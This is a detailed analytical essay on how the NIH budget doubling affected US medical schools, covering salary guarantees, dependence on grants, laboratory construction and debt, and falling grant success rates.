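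Of the 119 schools that offered tenure to basic scientists, 45 attached no financial guarantee to it. Another 59 guaranteed a specific amount, but only seven guaranteed the whole institutional salary. Most of the others guaranteed a base salary, and a few guaranteed a fixed sum or an amount tied to some standard. The remaining 15 had no clearly defined guarantee or some other arrangement. Clinical faculty had slightly less protection. Of the 111 schools that offered them tenure, 46 attached no financial guarantee and three guaranteed the whole institutional salary.

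The share of schools offering tenure without any guarantee of pay had been rising for a decade:

| Schools where tenure carried no financial guarantee | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For basic science faculty | 24% | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| For clinical faculty | 29% | 36% | 38% | 41% |

The AAMC attributed this to financial uncertainty, including weaker state and federal support and lower income from patients. That may be right for the later years, but both shares rose fastest between 1999 and 2002, when NIH's budget was growing by 14% a year, so a shortage of federal research money can't have been the reason then. Schools may have limited their promises because they were hiring people they could not afford to pay without grants. The percentages alone can't confirm this, and the change from 1999 to 2002 involved only about eight schools in each row.

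Medical schools also had little secure income with which to guarantee salaries. State and local support, tuition and endowments supplied only 14.7% of their revenue in 2008. Some schools explicitly withheld a salary guarantee through a status called "tenure of title". Drexel University's medical school described it as an honorary title that a professor held "without any right to, interest in, or expectation of any compensation". The University of South Florida's version also ruled out any right to future employment.

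Some clinical faculty could not get tenure at all. In 2005, six schools had no tenure system and another six generally limited tenure to basic scientists, according to the AAMC's *Supporting Data for "The Continued Evolution of Tenure Policies"* (2007). Where clinical faculty could get tenure, it often took longer than before. The share of schools with a probationary period of eight years or more rose from 26% in 1983 to 43% in 2005.

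Even a professor with a guarantee might not know what it was worth. The biochemist Charles Brenner earned tenure at Dartmouth Medical School, which told him it guaranteed 60% of his salary. He recalled in *Understanding faculty salaries* (Brenner, 2014) that nobody said whether this meant 60% of his highest salary or of some other figure. He gathered from informal conversations that the real guarantee was quite low. He understood why people avoided the subject, since few professors want to ask their department chair what would happen if they lost all their grants.

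### How research-track jobs differ

Research-track jobs often run for a fixed term and involve little teaching. Brenner wrote that a faculty member at a research institute might give a few lectures a year and have to bring in 90% to 100% of a 12-month salary. If four grants each pay a quarter of that salary and two end, the scientist might take a 50% pay cut. A professor at a teaching college typically gets nine months' pay from the college and needs grants only for the summer.

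Even tenure-track faculty can depend on grants for most of their pay. *Soft money, hard power* describes a US school of public health that paid about 20% of its tenure-track faculty's salaries, in return for teaching and committee work. They had to raise the rest from grants. Faculty off the tenure track generally had to raise their whole salary.

According to Brenner, these terms affected hiring. When grants were easier to win, research-oriented departments could use start-up packages to add faculty without worrying much about paying them later. Institutions with strong tenure and no tradition of cutting salaries hired more cautiously. He thought many departments had ended up with a payroll they could not afford if all their scientists lost their grants.

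### How much of their salary came from grants?

Estimates of how much medical faculty depended on soft money differ widely. Stephan describes universities where some scientists have no guaranteed pay, and Andrews spoke of researchers who had charged close to 100% of their salaries to grants. Bourne writes that in the 1970s universities used hard money to pay about 75% of the salaries of scientists who led research projects. He says universities now pay much less, so these scientists have to get most of their salary from grants.

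The AAMC published its own figures after Collins and Alberts criticized soft money in *Science*. The table comes from the AAMC's *Sponsored Program Salary Support to Medical School Faculty in 2009* (2011). "Sponsored programs" are grants and contracts from any outside source, and more than 70% of the money was federal.

| Average share of salary from grants and contracts, fiscal 2009 | All full-time faculty | Faculty with any salary from grants |
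|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15.4% | 36% |
| Faculty with an MD | 12% | 29% |
| Faculty without an MD, mostly PhDs | 32% | 49% |

The AAMC concluded that medical schools relied on grants for salaries far less than some critics had asserted. The average share of salary paid by grants was clearly not "close to 100%," but these figures are compatible with many scientists getting almost all their pay from grants.

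The AAMC found that faculty without an MD got an average of 49% of their pay from grants, but acknowledged that the share varied widely between individuals at the same school. For example, a department of ten PhDs on equal salaries would have the same average if four were on the research track and got 95% of their pay from grants, and six were tenured professors who got 18%.

The share of physicians' salaries that comes from grants can understate how much their research depends on them, because the AAMC's definition of salary, in its *Supplemental Information for Sponsored Programs Salary Support to Medical School Faculty* (2011), includes pay for treating patients. If a cardiologist earns $300,000 and spends 30% of her time on research, and grants pay for all of that time, they provide $90,000, or 30% of her salary. She looks about average in the table, even though the school pays nothing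 toward her research time. If her grants end, however, she can see more patients, which a PhD researcher can't do.

The AAMC also counted anyone who got at least $1 of salary from a grant as "research faculty", so a professor with 2% of her salary on a colleague's project lowered the average. The AAMC averaged the schools' percentages, so a school with 50 researchers counted as much as one with 1,000. Only 74 schools, or 56%, answered the survey, and the 49% figure comes from 47 of them. The AAMC said further checks suggested the results were representative of public and private schools, different regions, and schools with more or less research.

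The AAMC, the medical schools' association, opposed a proposal to limit how much salary universities could charge to grants, saying a cap could have a "devastating effect on the research enterprise". Most caps would hardly matter if grants paid only about a third of researchers' salaries everywhere, but the AAMC said a cap would hit the most productive scientists hardest, thereby conceding that some of them depended heavily on grants.

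Bourne's claim is harder to test. According to the AAMC, faculty without an MD who drew any salary from grants in 2009 got an average of 51% of their pay from other sources. If that group is comparable to the scientists Bourne had in mind, the share paid by universities fell from about 75% to no more than 51%. But he was writing about the leaders of research projects, while the AAMC's group also includes people who work on other scientists' grants. The 51% may not all be hard money, because the AAMC divided salaries only into sponsored programs and everything else.

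One comparison suggests less change. In 1968–69 almost half of medical school faculty received some salary from the federal government, and in 2009 47.6% received some from grants and contracts. The faculty was much larger and more clinical by then, and the later figure includes non-federal money, so the comparison doesn't refute Bourne. If dependence on grants did increase, it was probably because grants paid a larger part of each researcher's salary, rather than because a larger share of the faculty received them.

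The AAMC's figures also don't show whether the doubling made faculty more dependent on soft money, because the survey began in fiscal 2006, three years after the doubling ended. Over the next four years, the average share of pay that came from grants, among faculty with any grant salary, stayed between 36% and 40%. To measure the doubling's effect, researchers would need salary records for individual scientists from before 1998 until after 2003. Those records would have to show who had tenure and separate pay for research from pay for treating patients. Without them, the best-supported view is that near-total dependence on grants was common in some jobs, especially on the research track and in public health, but far from typical of medical school faculty.

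### What 25 new scientists cost Rochester

The University of Rochester's medical school expanded during the doubling, adding two buildings and several research centers and recruiting scientists. The neurologist Ray Dorsey, the school's dean David Guzick and their colleagues later calculated the cost of recruiting some of these scientists, in a study published in *Academic Medicine* in January 2009. The university's account of the study is in Medical Xpress' *Study* (2009).

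They followed 25 basic scientists whom the school had recruited between 1999 and 2004, 23 of them from outside the university. They added up the school's spending on these scientists and the grants the scientists won, through 2006 and in 2006 dollars. The recruits won $99.7 million in outside grants, or almost $4 million each on average, and all but one were still at the school in 2006.

About $70.7 million of the grant money covered direct costs, and the other $29.1 million went to the school for indirect costs. (The two parts add up to $99.8 million because of rounding.) Against that $29.1 million, the school had two kinds of expense:

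| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Start-up costs | 33.1 |
| Indirect costs | 35.9 |
| Total cost to the school | 69.0 |
| Indirect-cost payments received | −29.1 |
| Gap | 39.9 |

The $39.9 million gap was 40% of the $99.7 million in grants, so the school had to add 40 cents from other sources for every grant dollar these scientists won.

The start-up costs included laboratory renovations, equipment, and salaries for the scientists and their assistants that grants did not cover. These costs averaged $1.3 million per scientist and accounted for most of the gap. The school recovered 81% of its indirect costs, within the range of 70% to 90% that RAND estimated for universities in general. If it had recovered all of them, the subsidy would still have been 33 cents per grant dollar.

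Rochester would not have been paying the 23 outside recruits without the expansion, so it saved no money when grants paid their salaries.

The study's estimate of a 40-cent subsidy per grant dollar is partly a result of its data ending in 2006. A school pays most start-up costs in the first few years, while a successful scientist can keep winning grants for decades. For someone hired in 2004, the study includes most of the start-up package but only about two years of grants. Other studies put the subsidy for established scientists at 15 to 20 cents per grant dollar, according to Medical Xpress. If Rochester's 25 scientists won another $99.7 million after 2006 and needed a subsidy at that rate, their average subsidy over the whole period would fall to between 28 and 30 cents. Each renewal would lower the average further, though never to zero.

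That calculation assumes the grants continued. These scientists arrived when NIH money was growing quickly, and the study ended before most of the years of tight funding. Inside Higher Ed reported that Guzick thought universities expanding their research might see larger shortfalls as NIH money became scarcer.

The results might also differ elsewhere, because Rochester's medical school is private and the study covered only basic scientists. Sixteen of the 25 recruits were assistant professors and nine were full professors. The senior recruits won more grant money for each dollar the school spent on them, so a school that hired mostly established scientists might have done better. The study also excluded four recruits who had received no start-up package, which probably made the average recruit look more expensive. Rochester's accounts show that a school could recruit scientists who won millions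 of dollars each, in unusually good years for NIH funding, and still lose money on them, but one school's accounts can't establish how much the typical medical school lost on its expansion.

Guzick said research could benefit the community in ways that did not appear in the accounts, and a stronger reputation made it easier to recruit good scientists later. He did not conclude that universities should stop expanding. But the school had covered the gap from its endowment, donations, royalties and transfers from other parts of the medical center. When the study appeared during the financial crisis, he noted that endowments and fund-raising were among a university's most vulnerable sources of money.

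## How much laboratory space was built, when, and with whose money?

Rochester's two new buildings were part of a national surge in construction. In fiscal 2002 and 2003, American universities began building $7.4 billion worth of research facilities, more than twice as much as in 1998 and 1999. Some of these facilities were for fields other than biology and medicine, and many of the biological and medical ones opened only after the NIH budget had stopped growing.

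### Construction costs

The National Science Foundation (NSF) surveys universities every two years about the research space they have and the construction they have started. In 2005 it covered all universities and colleges that spent at least $1 million a year on research, according to the National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Research Facilities* (2007). The table below comes from the National Science Board's *Costs for new construction of S&E research space in academic institutions* (2008), except for the last column, which is calculated from the others. (The board oversees NSF.)

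| Fiscal years in which work started | All fields, $ billion | Biological sciences, $ billion | Medical sciences, $ billion | Biological and medical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 2.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 55% |
| 1992–93 | 2.81 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 58% |
| 1994–95 | 2.77 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 46% |
| 1996–97 | 3.11 | 0.58 | 1.04 | 52% |
| 1998–99 | 3.22 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 52% |
| 2000–01 | no data | no data | no data | no data |
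| 2002–03 | 7.39 | 1.94 | 2.26 | 57% |
| 2004–05 | 6.11 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 67% |
| 2006–07 (planned) | 7.90 | 2.33 | 2.18 | 57% |

The 2000–01 row is empty because NSF did not ask about construction costs in its 2001 survey. Data are therefore missing for the middle of the doubling, and construction could have started to rise sharply at any point between 1999 and 2002.

Until 1999, NSF counted projects costing more than $100,000, but from the 2003 survey it counted only those costing more than $250,000 in a single field. This change can't have caused the jump, since leaving out small projects lowers the later totals. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, but a rise of 129% in four years is far more than inflation could explain.

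NSF originally put the 2002–03 total at $7.6 billion, for 420 projects at 216 institutions, Inside Higher Ed reported. NSF reduced the figure after universities sent in corrections.

The NIH doubling was only part of the reason universities built so much. The Association for Psychological Science wrote that it had inspired campuses to finance record amounts of construction, but universities also doubled their spending on new space for the other fields, from $1.6 billion in 1998–99 to $3.2 billion in 2002–03. Spending on computer science space more than quadrupled. NIH pays for little computer science, so something else must also have encouraged universities to build, perhaps the strong economy of the late 1990s.

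If spending on biological and medical construction had grown only as fast as spending on construction in the other fields, it would have been $3.4 billion in 2002–03 instead of $4.2 billion. In 2004–05, when spending fell by 37% in the other fields but by only 2% in biology and medicine, it would have been $2.1 billion instead of $4.1 billion. Over the four years, the difference comes to about $2.8 billion, a third of the $8.3 billion spent on biological and medical space.

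The doubling is the obvious explanation for that third. The estimate is rough, and it would be too low if universities built some of their engineering or computing laboratories in the hope of winning NIH grants.

### Universities built less than they planned

The $7.9 billion in the last row of the table is what universities planned to spend in 2006–07. They started buildings costing $5.9 billion, according to *Costs for new construction of science and engineering research space*, from NSF's statistics office, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The gap was larger for 2004–05. Universities planned to build 19 million square feet for $9.1 billion, according to SSTI, an organization that promotes regional science and technology, but started 10.2 million square feet for $6.1 billion.

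This kind of shortfall is normal. Universities started building only 59% of the space they had planned for 2014–15, and the National Science Foundation (2017) attributed such gaps to changes in budgets and priorities, among other things.

The decline after 2003 was much steeper in floor area than in spending. In Tradeline's *Survey Points to Continued Slow Growth*, the manager of the NSF survey said that universities started 50% less space in 2010–11 than at the 2002–03 peak. The 2018 edition of the National Science Board's construction table lists 8.1 million square feet for 2010–11, so the peak must have been about 16 million.

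The next table combines these sources with two others. The plans for 2006–07 come from the National Science Board's *New construction of S&E research space in academic institutions*, and those for 2008–09 and 2010–11 come from Instrument Business Outlook's *Growth Rate of Research Space Increases*. The last column is calculated from the sources' figures.

| Fiscal years | Planned, million sq ft | Started, million sq ft | Cost of space started, $ billion | Cost per sq ft |
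|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | not available | about 16 | 7.4 | about $460 |
| 2004–05 | 19 | 10.2 | 6.1 | $600 |
| 2006–07 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 | $670 |
| 2008–09 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | $740 |
| 2010–11 | 10.3 | 8.1 | 6.4 | $790 |

In 2008–09, universities spent nearly as much on construction as they had at the peak but got about 40% less space. Building prices probably rose, and universities may also have built more elaborate laboratories, but the surveys don't show how much each contributed. Universities that started building late paid more per square foot while NIH's budget was losing purchasing power.

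### How much did research space grow?

Stephan gives two figures, covering different fields, for the growth of university research space. Space for the biological, biomedical and health sciences grew by one-third between 2001 and 2006, while space for all fields combined grew by 30% between 2001 and 2011.

The figures below through 2005 come from NSF's 2005 survey, and those for later years come from the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018*. All cover only academic institutions.

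| Fiscal year | All fields, million sq ft | Biological and medical, million sq ft | Biological and medical growth since 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 143 | 56.2 | |
| 2001 | 155 | 61.2 | |
| 2003 | 173 | 70.9 | 16% |
| 2005 | 185 | 78.2 | 28% |
| 2007 | 188 | 81.8 | 34% |
| 2009 | 196 | 86.6 | 42% |
| 2011 | 202 | 90.4 | 48% |

Stephan's figure of one-third matches the one for 2007, as NSF did not conduct a survey in 2006. Her figure of 30% growth is correct for all fields combined between 2001 and 2011. Over that decade, biological and medical space grew by 48% and accounted for about 62% of all the space added.

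Adding medical and biological space together is safer than tracking either field alone. Between 2005 and 2007, reported medical space fell from 39.7 to 37.0 million square feet, while biological space rose from 38.5 to 44.8 million. The National Science Board gives no growth rate for biological sciences for that period, which suggests that the definition changed and some laboratories moved from one category to the other.

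Some of the growth may also have been space that universities took over from independent hospitals, which NSF counts separately. The hospitals' biological and medical research space fell by 1.1 million square feet between 2001 and 2003. Even if universities had taken over all of it, it would account for only about 11 percent of the 9.7 million square feet they added in those two years.

Biological and medical space at universities grew by about 2.7% a year between 1988 and 1998. At that rate it would have reached 67.6 million square feet in 2005, but it reached 78.2 million, or 16% more. By a similar calculation, medical schools had only about 5% more PhDs on their faculties in 2004 than the earlier trend implied. The two estimates cover different institutions, and the faculty counts leave out postdocs and technicians, who could have filled some of the extra space. Still, the doubling seems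 to have increased space more than it increased the number of permanent scientists.

### When did the new laboratories open?

A university has to find the money for a laboratory, design it and build it before scientists can move in. The doubling lasted only five years, so a university that waited for the first few budget increases before deciding to build could easily open its laboratory after the last increase.

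Research space in biology and medicine grew by 16% between 2001 and 2003, before most of the buildings started in 2002–03 could have been finished. So much of that growth probably came from buildings begun in 2000 or 2001, the years for which NSF has no cost data. Universities may also have added space by leasing it or converting existing rooms, although they leased only 5% of their research space in 2005.

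Universities added about 34 million square feet of biological and medical space between 1998 and 2011, most of it after the NIH doubling ended. About 15 million square feet was in use by 2003, and the other 19 million opened over the next eight years. The University of Virginia, for example, expanded its biomedical laboratories from 233,000 to 416,000 square feet between 2007 and 2013, according to WGBH's *U.S. Science Suffering From Booms and Busts in Funding* (2014).

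The University of Pennsylvania was building a $370 million biomedical research tower that it expected to finish in 2010, seven years after the doubling ended. During construction, Glen Gaulton, an executive vice dean of the medical school, told the student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, that he expected NIH funding to grow by 3% to 5% a year again. If it didn't, the university might put off finishing the laboratories and other facilities on two floors.

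Leaving two floors unfinished would have saved the cost of fitting them out and let Penn wait to see whether it had enough grants to fill them, but it would not have recovered the money already spent on the structure. Gaulton's forecast was also optimistic. NIH's regular budget grew by 1.5% in fiscal 2008 and 3.2% in fiscal 2009, so it reached the bottom of his range only in 2009.

Universities started $4.2 billion of biological and medical construction in fiscal 2002–03 and $4.1 billion in the following two years. The newspaper also said that most medical schools had not started construction until after 2003. That may be true of the number of schools, but the money was split almost evenly between the two periods. Many universities had therefore committed to building before they could know how abruptly the NIH budget would stop growing, while others began when the slowdown was already visible.

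### Who paid for the buildings?

The figures below come from the National Science Board's *Source of funds for new construction of S&E research space* (2008) and cover doctorate-granting institutions, which accounted for at least 91% of construction spending in these years.

| Fiscal years in which work started | Total, $ billion | Federal government | State and local government | Institutional and other |
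|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | 2.84 | 9% | 31% | 60% |
| 1998–99 | 2.56 | 8% | 34% | 58% |
| 2002–03 | 7.19 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 2004–05 | 5.85 | 7% | 22% | 71% |

Institutional funds, the universities' own category, made up two-thirds of the increase in funding between 1998–99 and 2002–03, and state and local governments supplied most of the rest. State and local funds then fell by almost half, from $2.3 billion to $1.3 billion. Institutional funds fell by only 9%, so their share of the total rose to 71%.

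The 1998–99 row may be incomplete. For all institutions, the table of funding sources totals $2.77 billion in those years, while the table of costs by field totals $3.22 billion. The board does not explain the difference.

The third column also understates the importance of federal money, because it counts only the government's direct contributions to construction. It leaves out the indirect-cost payments through which the government later reimburses universities for depreciation and interest. Universities can also put earlier indirect-cost payments toward a new building, and NSF counts that money as institutional.

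"Institutional and other" covers operating funds, endowments, private donations, recovered indirect costs, tax-exempt bonds and other borrowing. Lenders pay no federal income tax on the interest from tax-exempt bonds, so universities can borrow at lower rates. A university that received $100 million from a donor therefore looks the same in the table as one that borrowed $100 million and has to make payments for decades.

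Gifts and borrowing were both common ways to pay for new buildings. Stephan mentions David Koch's gift of $50 million toward a cancer research institute at MIT, and also describes campuses that issued bonds because they didn't have the money to build. Kei Koizumi, who followed research budgets at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told The Daily Pennsylvanian that universities were financing many of these projects through debt, though NSF's table doesn't show how many.

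### How much did medical schools borrow?

The AAMC's surveys of medical schools come closer to answering that question. According to Stephan, who cites Heinig and colleagues, the average school's yearly debt service for buildings grew from $3.5 million in 2003 to $6.9 million in 2008. But Heinig and colleagues published their article in September 2007, so the 2008 figure must have been a projection, probably based on loans that schools had already taken out or planned to take out. It doesn't show what schools actually paid that year.

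At 5% interest over 30 years, as in the earlier example, payments of $3.5 million a year would support a loan of about $54 million, and payments of $6.9 million a year would support one of about $106 million. The average school was therefore adding about $52 million of debt. If all 125 medical schools had borrowed that much, the total would have been about $6.5 billion.

For comparison, universities started $8.3 billion of biological and medical construction between fiscal 2002 and 2005. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because they cover different institutions and years, and some of the debt may have paid for buildings with other uses. They do suggest that borrowing was a major source of the money. The average doesn't show how the debt was distributed, since half the schools could have borrowed $104 million each and the other half nothing.

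### What did medical schools expect from NIH?

In 2006 the AAMC surveyed 84 medical schools, about two-thirds of the total. The schools intended to expand their research space by 26% and expected their NIH grants to grow by 30% between 2003 and 2008, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian. Howard Dickler of the AAMC called this "a disconnect."

The expansion of space largely happened. Biological and medical space at all academic institutions was 22% larger in 2009 than in 2003, and 28% larger in 2011. NIH's budget grew more slowly, from $27.2 billion in fiscal 2003 to $29.6 billion in fiscal 2008, which was a rise of 9% in dollars but a fall of 11% after inflation. Growth of 30% would have taken it to about $35.4 billion. The budget was still only $30.3 billion in 2015, according to *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020*, and it reached $35.4 billion during the large increases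 of the next five years, about a decade later than the schools expected.

In 2003, the schools' forecast would have looked cautious by the standards of the previous three decades. An increase of 30% over five years is about 5.4% a year, and NIH's budget had grown by an average of nearly 9% a year since 1971, according to Heinig and colleagues. A school that extended that average would have expected an increase of 54%.

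The forecast is harder to defend as a view held in 2006. By then the budget was only 5% above its 2003 level and would have had to grow another 24% in two years to meet the forecast. Congress gave universities some reason for hope that year, when a committee recommended increases of 7% for 2008 and 8% for 2009. The increases did not come, according to testimony in Harvard University's *Why Consecutive Years of Flat Funding of the NIH*. Even with the first increase, NIH's 2008 budget would have been only about 15% above its 2003 level, half the growth the schools expected. Some schools may have reported assumptions from plans made years earlier.

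A school could also expect its own grants to grow faster than NIH's budget if it thought its new laboratories and scientists would win money from competitors. That could have worked for a few schools, but hardly for 84. If the 84 schools began with two-thirds of the NIH money going to medical schools, and that total grew by 9%, in line with the budget, the remaining schools' grants would have had to fall by about a third for the 84 schools' grants to grow by 30%. The remaining schools were competing for the same grants, and some of them also had new buildings to fill.

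## Why did grants become harder to win after the budget had doubled?

Universities were filling new laboratories with scientists who needed grants, and the number of awards did not keep up. Between fiscal 1998 and 2006, applications to NIH rose by 89% and awards by 21%. The success rate fell from 31% to 20%, even though NIH's budget more than doubled over the same period.

The figures below come from NIH (2012) and cover research project grants, the category that includes the R01. They include only grants that competed for funding in a given year. FASEB's *NIH Funding Trends Slide Deck 2019 Update* (2019) divides these into new projects and renewals.

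| Fiscal year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24,151 | 7,518 | 31% | $255,000 |
| 1999 | 26,408 | 8,556 | 32% | $294,000 |
| 2000 | 27,798 | 8,765 | 32% | $332,000 |
| 2001 | 28,368 | 9,098 | 32% | $333,000 |
| 2002 | 30,068 | 9,396 | 31% | $339,000 |
| 2003 | 34,710 | 10,393 | 30% | $338,000 |
| 2004 | 40,861 | 10,052 | 25% | $356,000 |
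| 2005 | 43,069 | 9,599 | 22% | $355,000 |
| 2006 | 45,688 | 9,128 | 20% | $368,000 |
| 2007 | 47,455 | 10,100 | 21% | $368,000 |
| 2008 | 43,467 | 9,460 | 22% | $379,000 |
| 2009 | 43,140 | 8,881 | 21% | $419,000 |

The later rows are not quite comparable with the earlier ones. In 2007 the category grew to include National Library of Medicine grants, according to NIH's definition of the success rate. NSF's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) notes that the 2009 row excludes applications that the stimulus act funded.

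The doubling never made grants easier to win, because applications rose by 44% between 1998 and 2003 while awards rose by only 38%. Over the next three years, applications rose by another 32% and awards fell by 12%.

About two-fifths of the increase in applications since 1998 was for the R21, a smaller and shorter grant than the R01. Scientists submitted 959 R21 applications in 1998 and 9,934 in 2006, when only 15% succeeded. But the R21 did little to lower the overall success rate, which would have been 21% in 2006 without it.

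### Was the success rate 25% or 30%?

Stephan writes that the success rate fell from over 30% at the start of the doubling to 20% by 2006, which matches the table below. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put it at roughly 25% throughout the doubling, a level they say NIH considered desirable, but their figure is for new R01 projects. Scientists renewing an existing R01 succeeded about twice as often, and the table's last row combines the two groups.

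| R01 success rate | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New projects | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Renewals | 47.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| Both together | 30.0% | 30.1% | 20.7% | 23.6% |

Success rates in 1993, five years before the doubling began, were nearly as low as in 2006. Scientists who had never held an R01 or similar grant succeeded with 15.6% of their applications in 1993 and 14.7% in 2006. For those with previous funding, the rates were 27.4% and 23.6%. Universities planning to expand in 1998 could have seen from the 1993 figures how hard grants could be to win.

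### Why one flat year cuts new awards so sharply

Most of NIH's money is already committed, so it can pay for new awards only with money freed by grants that are ending and with growth in its budget. When the budget stops growing, new awards depend entirely on the money from ending grants.

Suppose every grant costs the same and lasts four years, and that NIH's budget has been growing by 15% a year. In the last four years of growth, NIH makes 66, 76, 87 and then 100 new awards, so it ends up paying for 329 grants. The next year, the budget is flat. The 66 oldest grants end, so NIH can make only 66 new awards.

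In this example, 30% of 333 applications succeed in the last year of growth. If applications rise by 10% to 367 in the first flat year, the success rate falls to 18%. The table continues the example with the budget and the number of applications held constant.

| Year | Grants ending | New awards | Applications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 57 | 100 | 333 | 30% |
| Flat year 1 | 66 | 66 | 367 | 18% |
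| Flat year 2 | 76 | 76 | 367 | 21% |
| Flat year 3 | 87 | 87 | 367 | 24% |
| Flat year 4 | 100 | 100 | 367 | 27% |
| Flat year 5 | 66 | 66 | 367 | 18% |

To make 100 awards again in the first flat year, NIH would have needed a budget increase of about 10%, the same increase research advocates requested for fiscal 2004. The example also leaves out the 4% yearly increases NIH had promised existing grant holders. With those included, NIH could have made only about 55 new awards.

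The real drop was slower and smaller than in the example. Project grant awards fell by 3% in 2004 and by 12% between 2003 and 2006, although Freeman and Van Reenen found that awards for new R01 projects fell by 20%. The drop was milder partly because the budget still grew a little, and partly because NIH had spent some of the doubling on larger awards, so the number of awards had grown by less than 7% a year. The number of awards made in 2000, many of which ended around 2004, was 84% of the 2003 number, compared with 66% in the example.

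NIH's budget for these grants grew by $949 million between 2003 and 2006, but the cost of grants already under way grew by $1,023 million. That left 4.5% less money for new and renewed awards, before adjusting for inflation.

In 2006 NIH cut continuing grants by 2.35% to pay for more awards to new researchers. By a rough calculation, the cut saved $270 million, enough for about 700 average-sized awards. NIH squeezed existing grants again in 2007, and the number of awards rose by 11%.

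Some recovery was due anyway as the large groups of grants from the end of the doubling expired. Elias Zerhouni, then NIH's director, called this "budget cycling" in *NIH at the Crossroads*, a 2006 slide deck, and expected it to help in 2007. The recovery did not last. NIH spent about $3.7 billion on new and renewed awards in both 2007 and 2009, but the average award cost 14% more in 2009, and the number of awards fell to 8,881.

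Commitments to multiyear grants can limit new awards even without a budget boom. In 2025 a new policy required NIH to pay for multiyear grants in a lump sum, which uses several years' money at once. The number of researchers winning R01s fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a summary from AONL, an association of nursing leaders. NIH leaders acknowledged that the policy had probably reduced awards to early-career researchers.

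### Why hiring depends on growth

Hiring can fall sharply when a budget merely levels off. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with the accelerator model of business investment. When demand for its products rises, a company builds factories quickly. Once it has enough, it only needs to replace those that wear out, so its investment drops even though its sales have not.

For research, they write the model as:

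**Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁**

K is the number of scientists doing research in year t, I is the number of newly trained scientists who join them, and δ is the share who leave each year.

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year. It needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size, but 150 to grow by 10%. After five years of 10% growth, it has 1,611 scientists, and it took on 220 recruits in the fifth year. If it then stops growing, it needs only 81 the next year. Recruitment has fallen by 63%, although the field is larger than ever and nobody has lost a job.

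Faculty hiring fits this pattern reasonably well, since the number of PhDs on medical school faculties peaked in 2004. Construction fits it less well, because universities had already committed to buildings that took years to finish.

### The case for growing gradually

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that a steadier increase would have produced more research for the same money. An expanding laboratory has to hire people, buy equipment and interrupt its existing work. They assume that these adjustment costs rise faster than the size of the expansion, so building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one.

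In a common version of this assumption, the cost is proportional to the square of the change. Adding 100 laboratories in one year then costs a university 100², or 10,000 units. Adding 20 a year for five years costs 5 × 20², or 2,000 units, and adding 10 a year for ten years costs 1,000.

Gradual growth would also have made the drop in new awards smaller, though it would not have prevented it. Doubling the budget over ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. At that rate, the first flat year in the four-year example would allow 81 new awards instead of 66.

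There is less evidence that the doubling wasted money. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a count showing that biomedical publications from US laboratories kept growing at the same steady rate after 1999. They also cite a study of scientists who narrowly won or missed NIH grants between 1980 and 2000, which found that winning made only a small difference to how much they published. But they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and publication counts don't measure quality. The studies they cite for high adjustment costs concern research and development in general, and they did not measure those costs at NIH.

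Waiting to fund research also delays its results. In their shorter article in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better. A ten-year plan would also have depended on ten separate decisions by Congress, some in years when the economy was weaker and money was tighter. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested adding a little extra to each grant in good years and requiring universities to save it for bridge funding when growth slowed.

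### Why did scientists apply more as their odds fell?

The number of applications may not fall when grants become harder to win. A scientist can apply more than once, and one whose grant is ending may have to close her laboratory if she stops applying.

Suppose a scientist's chance of winning a grant with each application falls from 30% to 20%. If she submits two applications instead of one, and the results are independent, her chance of winning at least one grant is 36%, higher than the original 30%. But this doesn't work if everyone does it. If 100 scientists compete for 20 grants and each submits two applications instead of one, the success rate per application falls from 20% to 10%, and there are still only 20 grants.

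Freeman and Van Reenen built a simple model in which each researcher wants one grant and can submit no proposals, one or two. The strongest researchers submit one because they are almost certain to win. Those with lower chances submit two if the chances still justify the work, and the rest do not apply. When NIH makes fewer awards, some strong researchers no longer feel sure of winning with one proposal, so they submit a second.

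Their data show that scientists had to apply more times to win a grant. The average winner of a new R01 needed 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007, and for renewals the average rose from 1.5 to 1.9. Only 8% of first submissions for new projects succeeded in 2007, down from 17% in 2003. Many scientists therefore revised rejected applications in response to the reviewers' comments and resubmitted them.

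The official figures understate this extra work, because NIH counts an application only once if the scientist revises and resubmits it in the same fiscal year. They also understate a scientist's chance of ending the year with a grant. Zerhouni pointed out that 27.6% of R01 applicants won a grant in the latest year, while 22.3% of applications were funded.

Writing so many proposals takes time away from research and from reviewing other people's proposals. Freeman and Van Reenen expected that repeated failure would eventually drive some scientists out, and that applications would then fall. Applications fell by 8% in 2008, but NIH's figures do not show whether scientists had given up.

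### How did NIH's director explain the falling success rate?

Zerhouni named three causes: universities had built new research capacity and hired new faculty, the budget had grown more slowly than prices since 2003, and budget cycling had left little money for new awards in 2006. He attributed about 80% of the fall in the success rate to increased demand for grants, and about 20% to inflation and the higher cost of each grant.

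NIH's figures roughly support that split for the years after 2003. If NIH had made as many awards in 2005 as in 2003, the increase in applications alone would have lowered the success rate from 30% to 24%. The actual rate was 22%, so applications account for about three-quarters of the drop.

To show that capacity had grown, Zerhouni cited a survey in which 99 of the 125 medical schools reported their investment in research facilities. They reported $3.2 billion for 1990–97, $5.4 billion for 1998–2002 and $9.5 billion for 2003–07, part of which they had not yet spent when he presented the figures.

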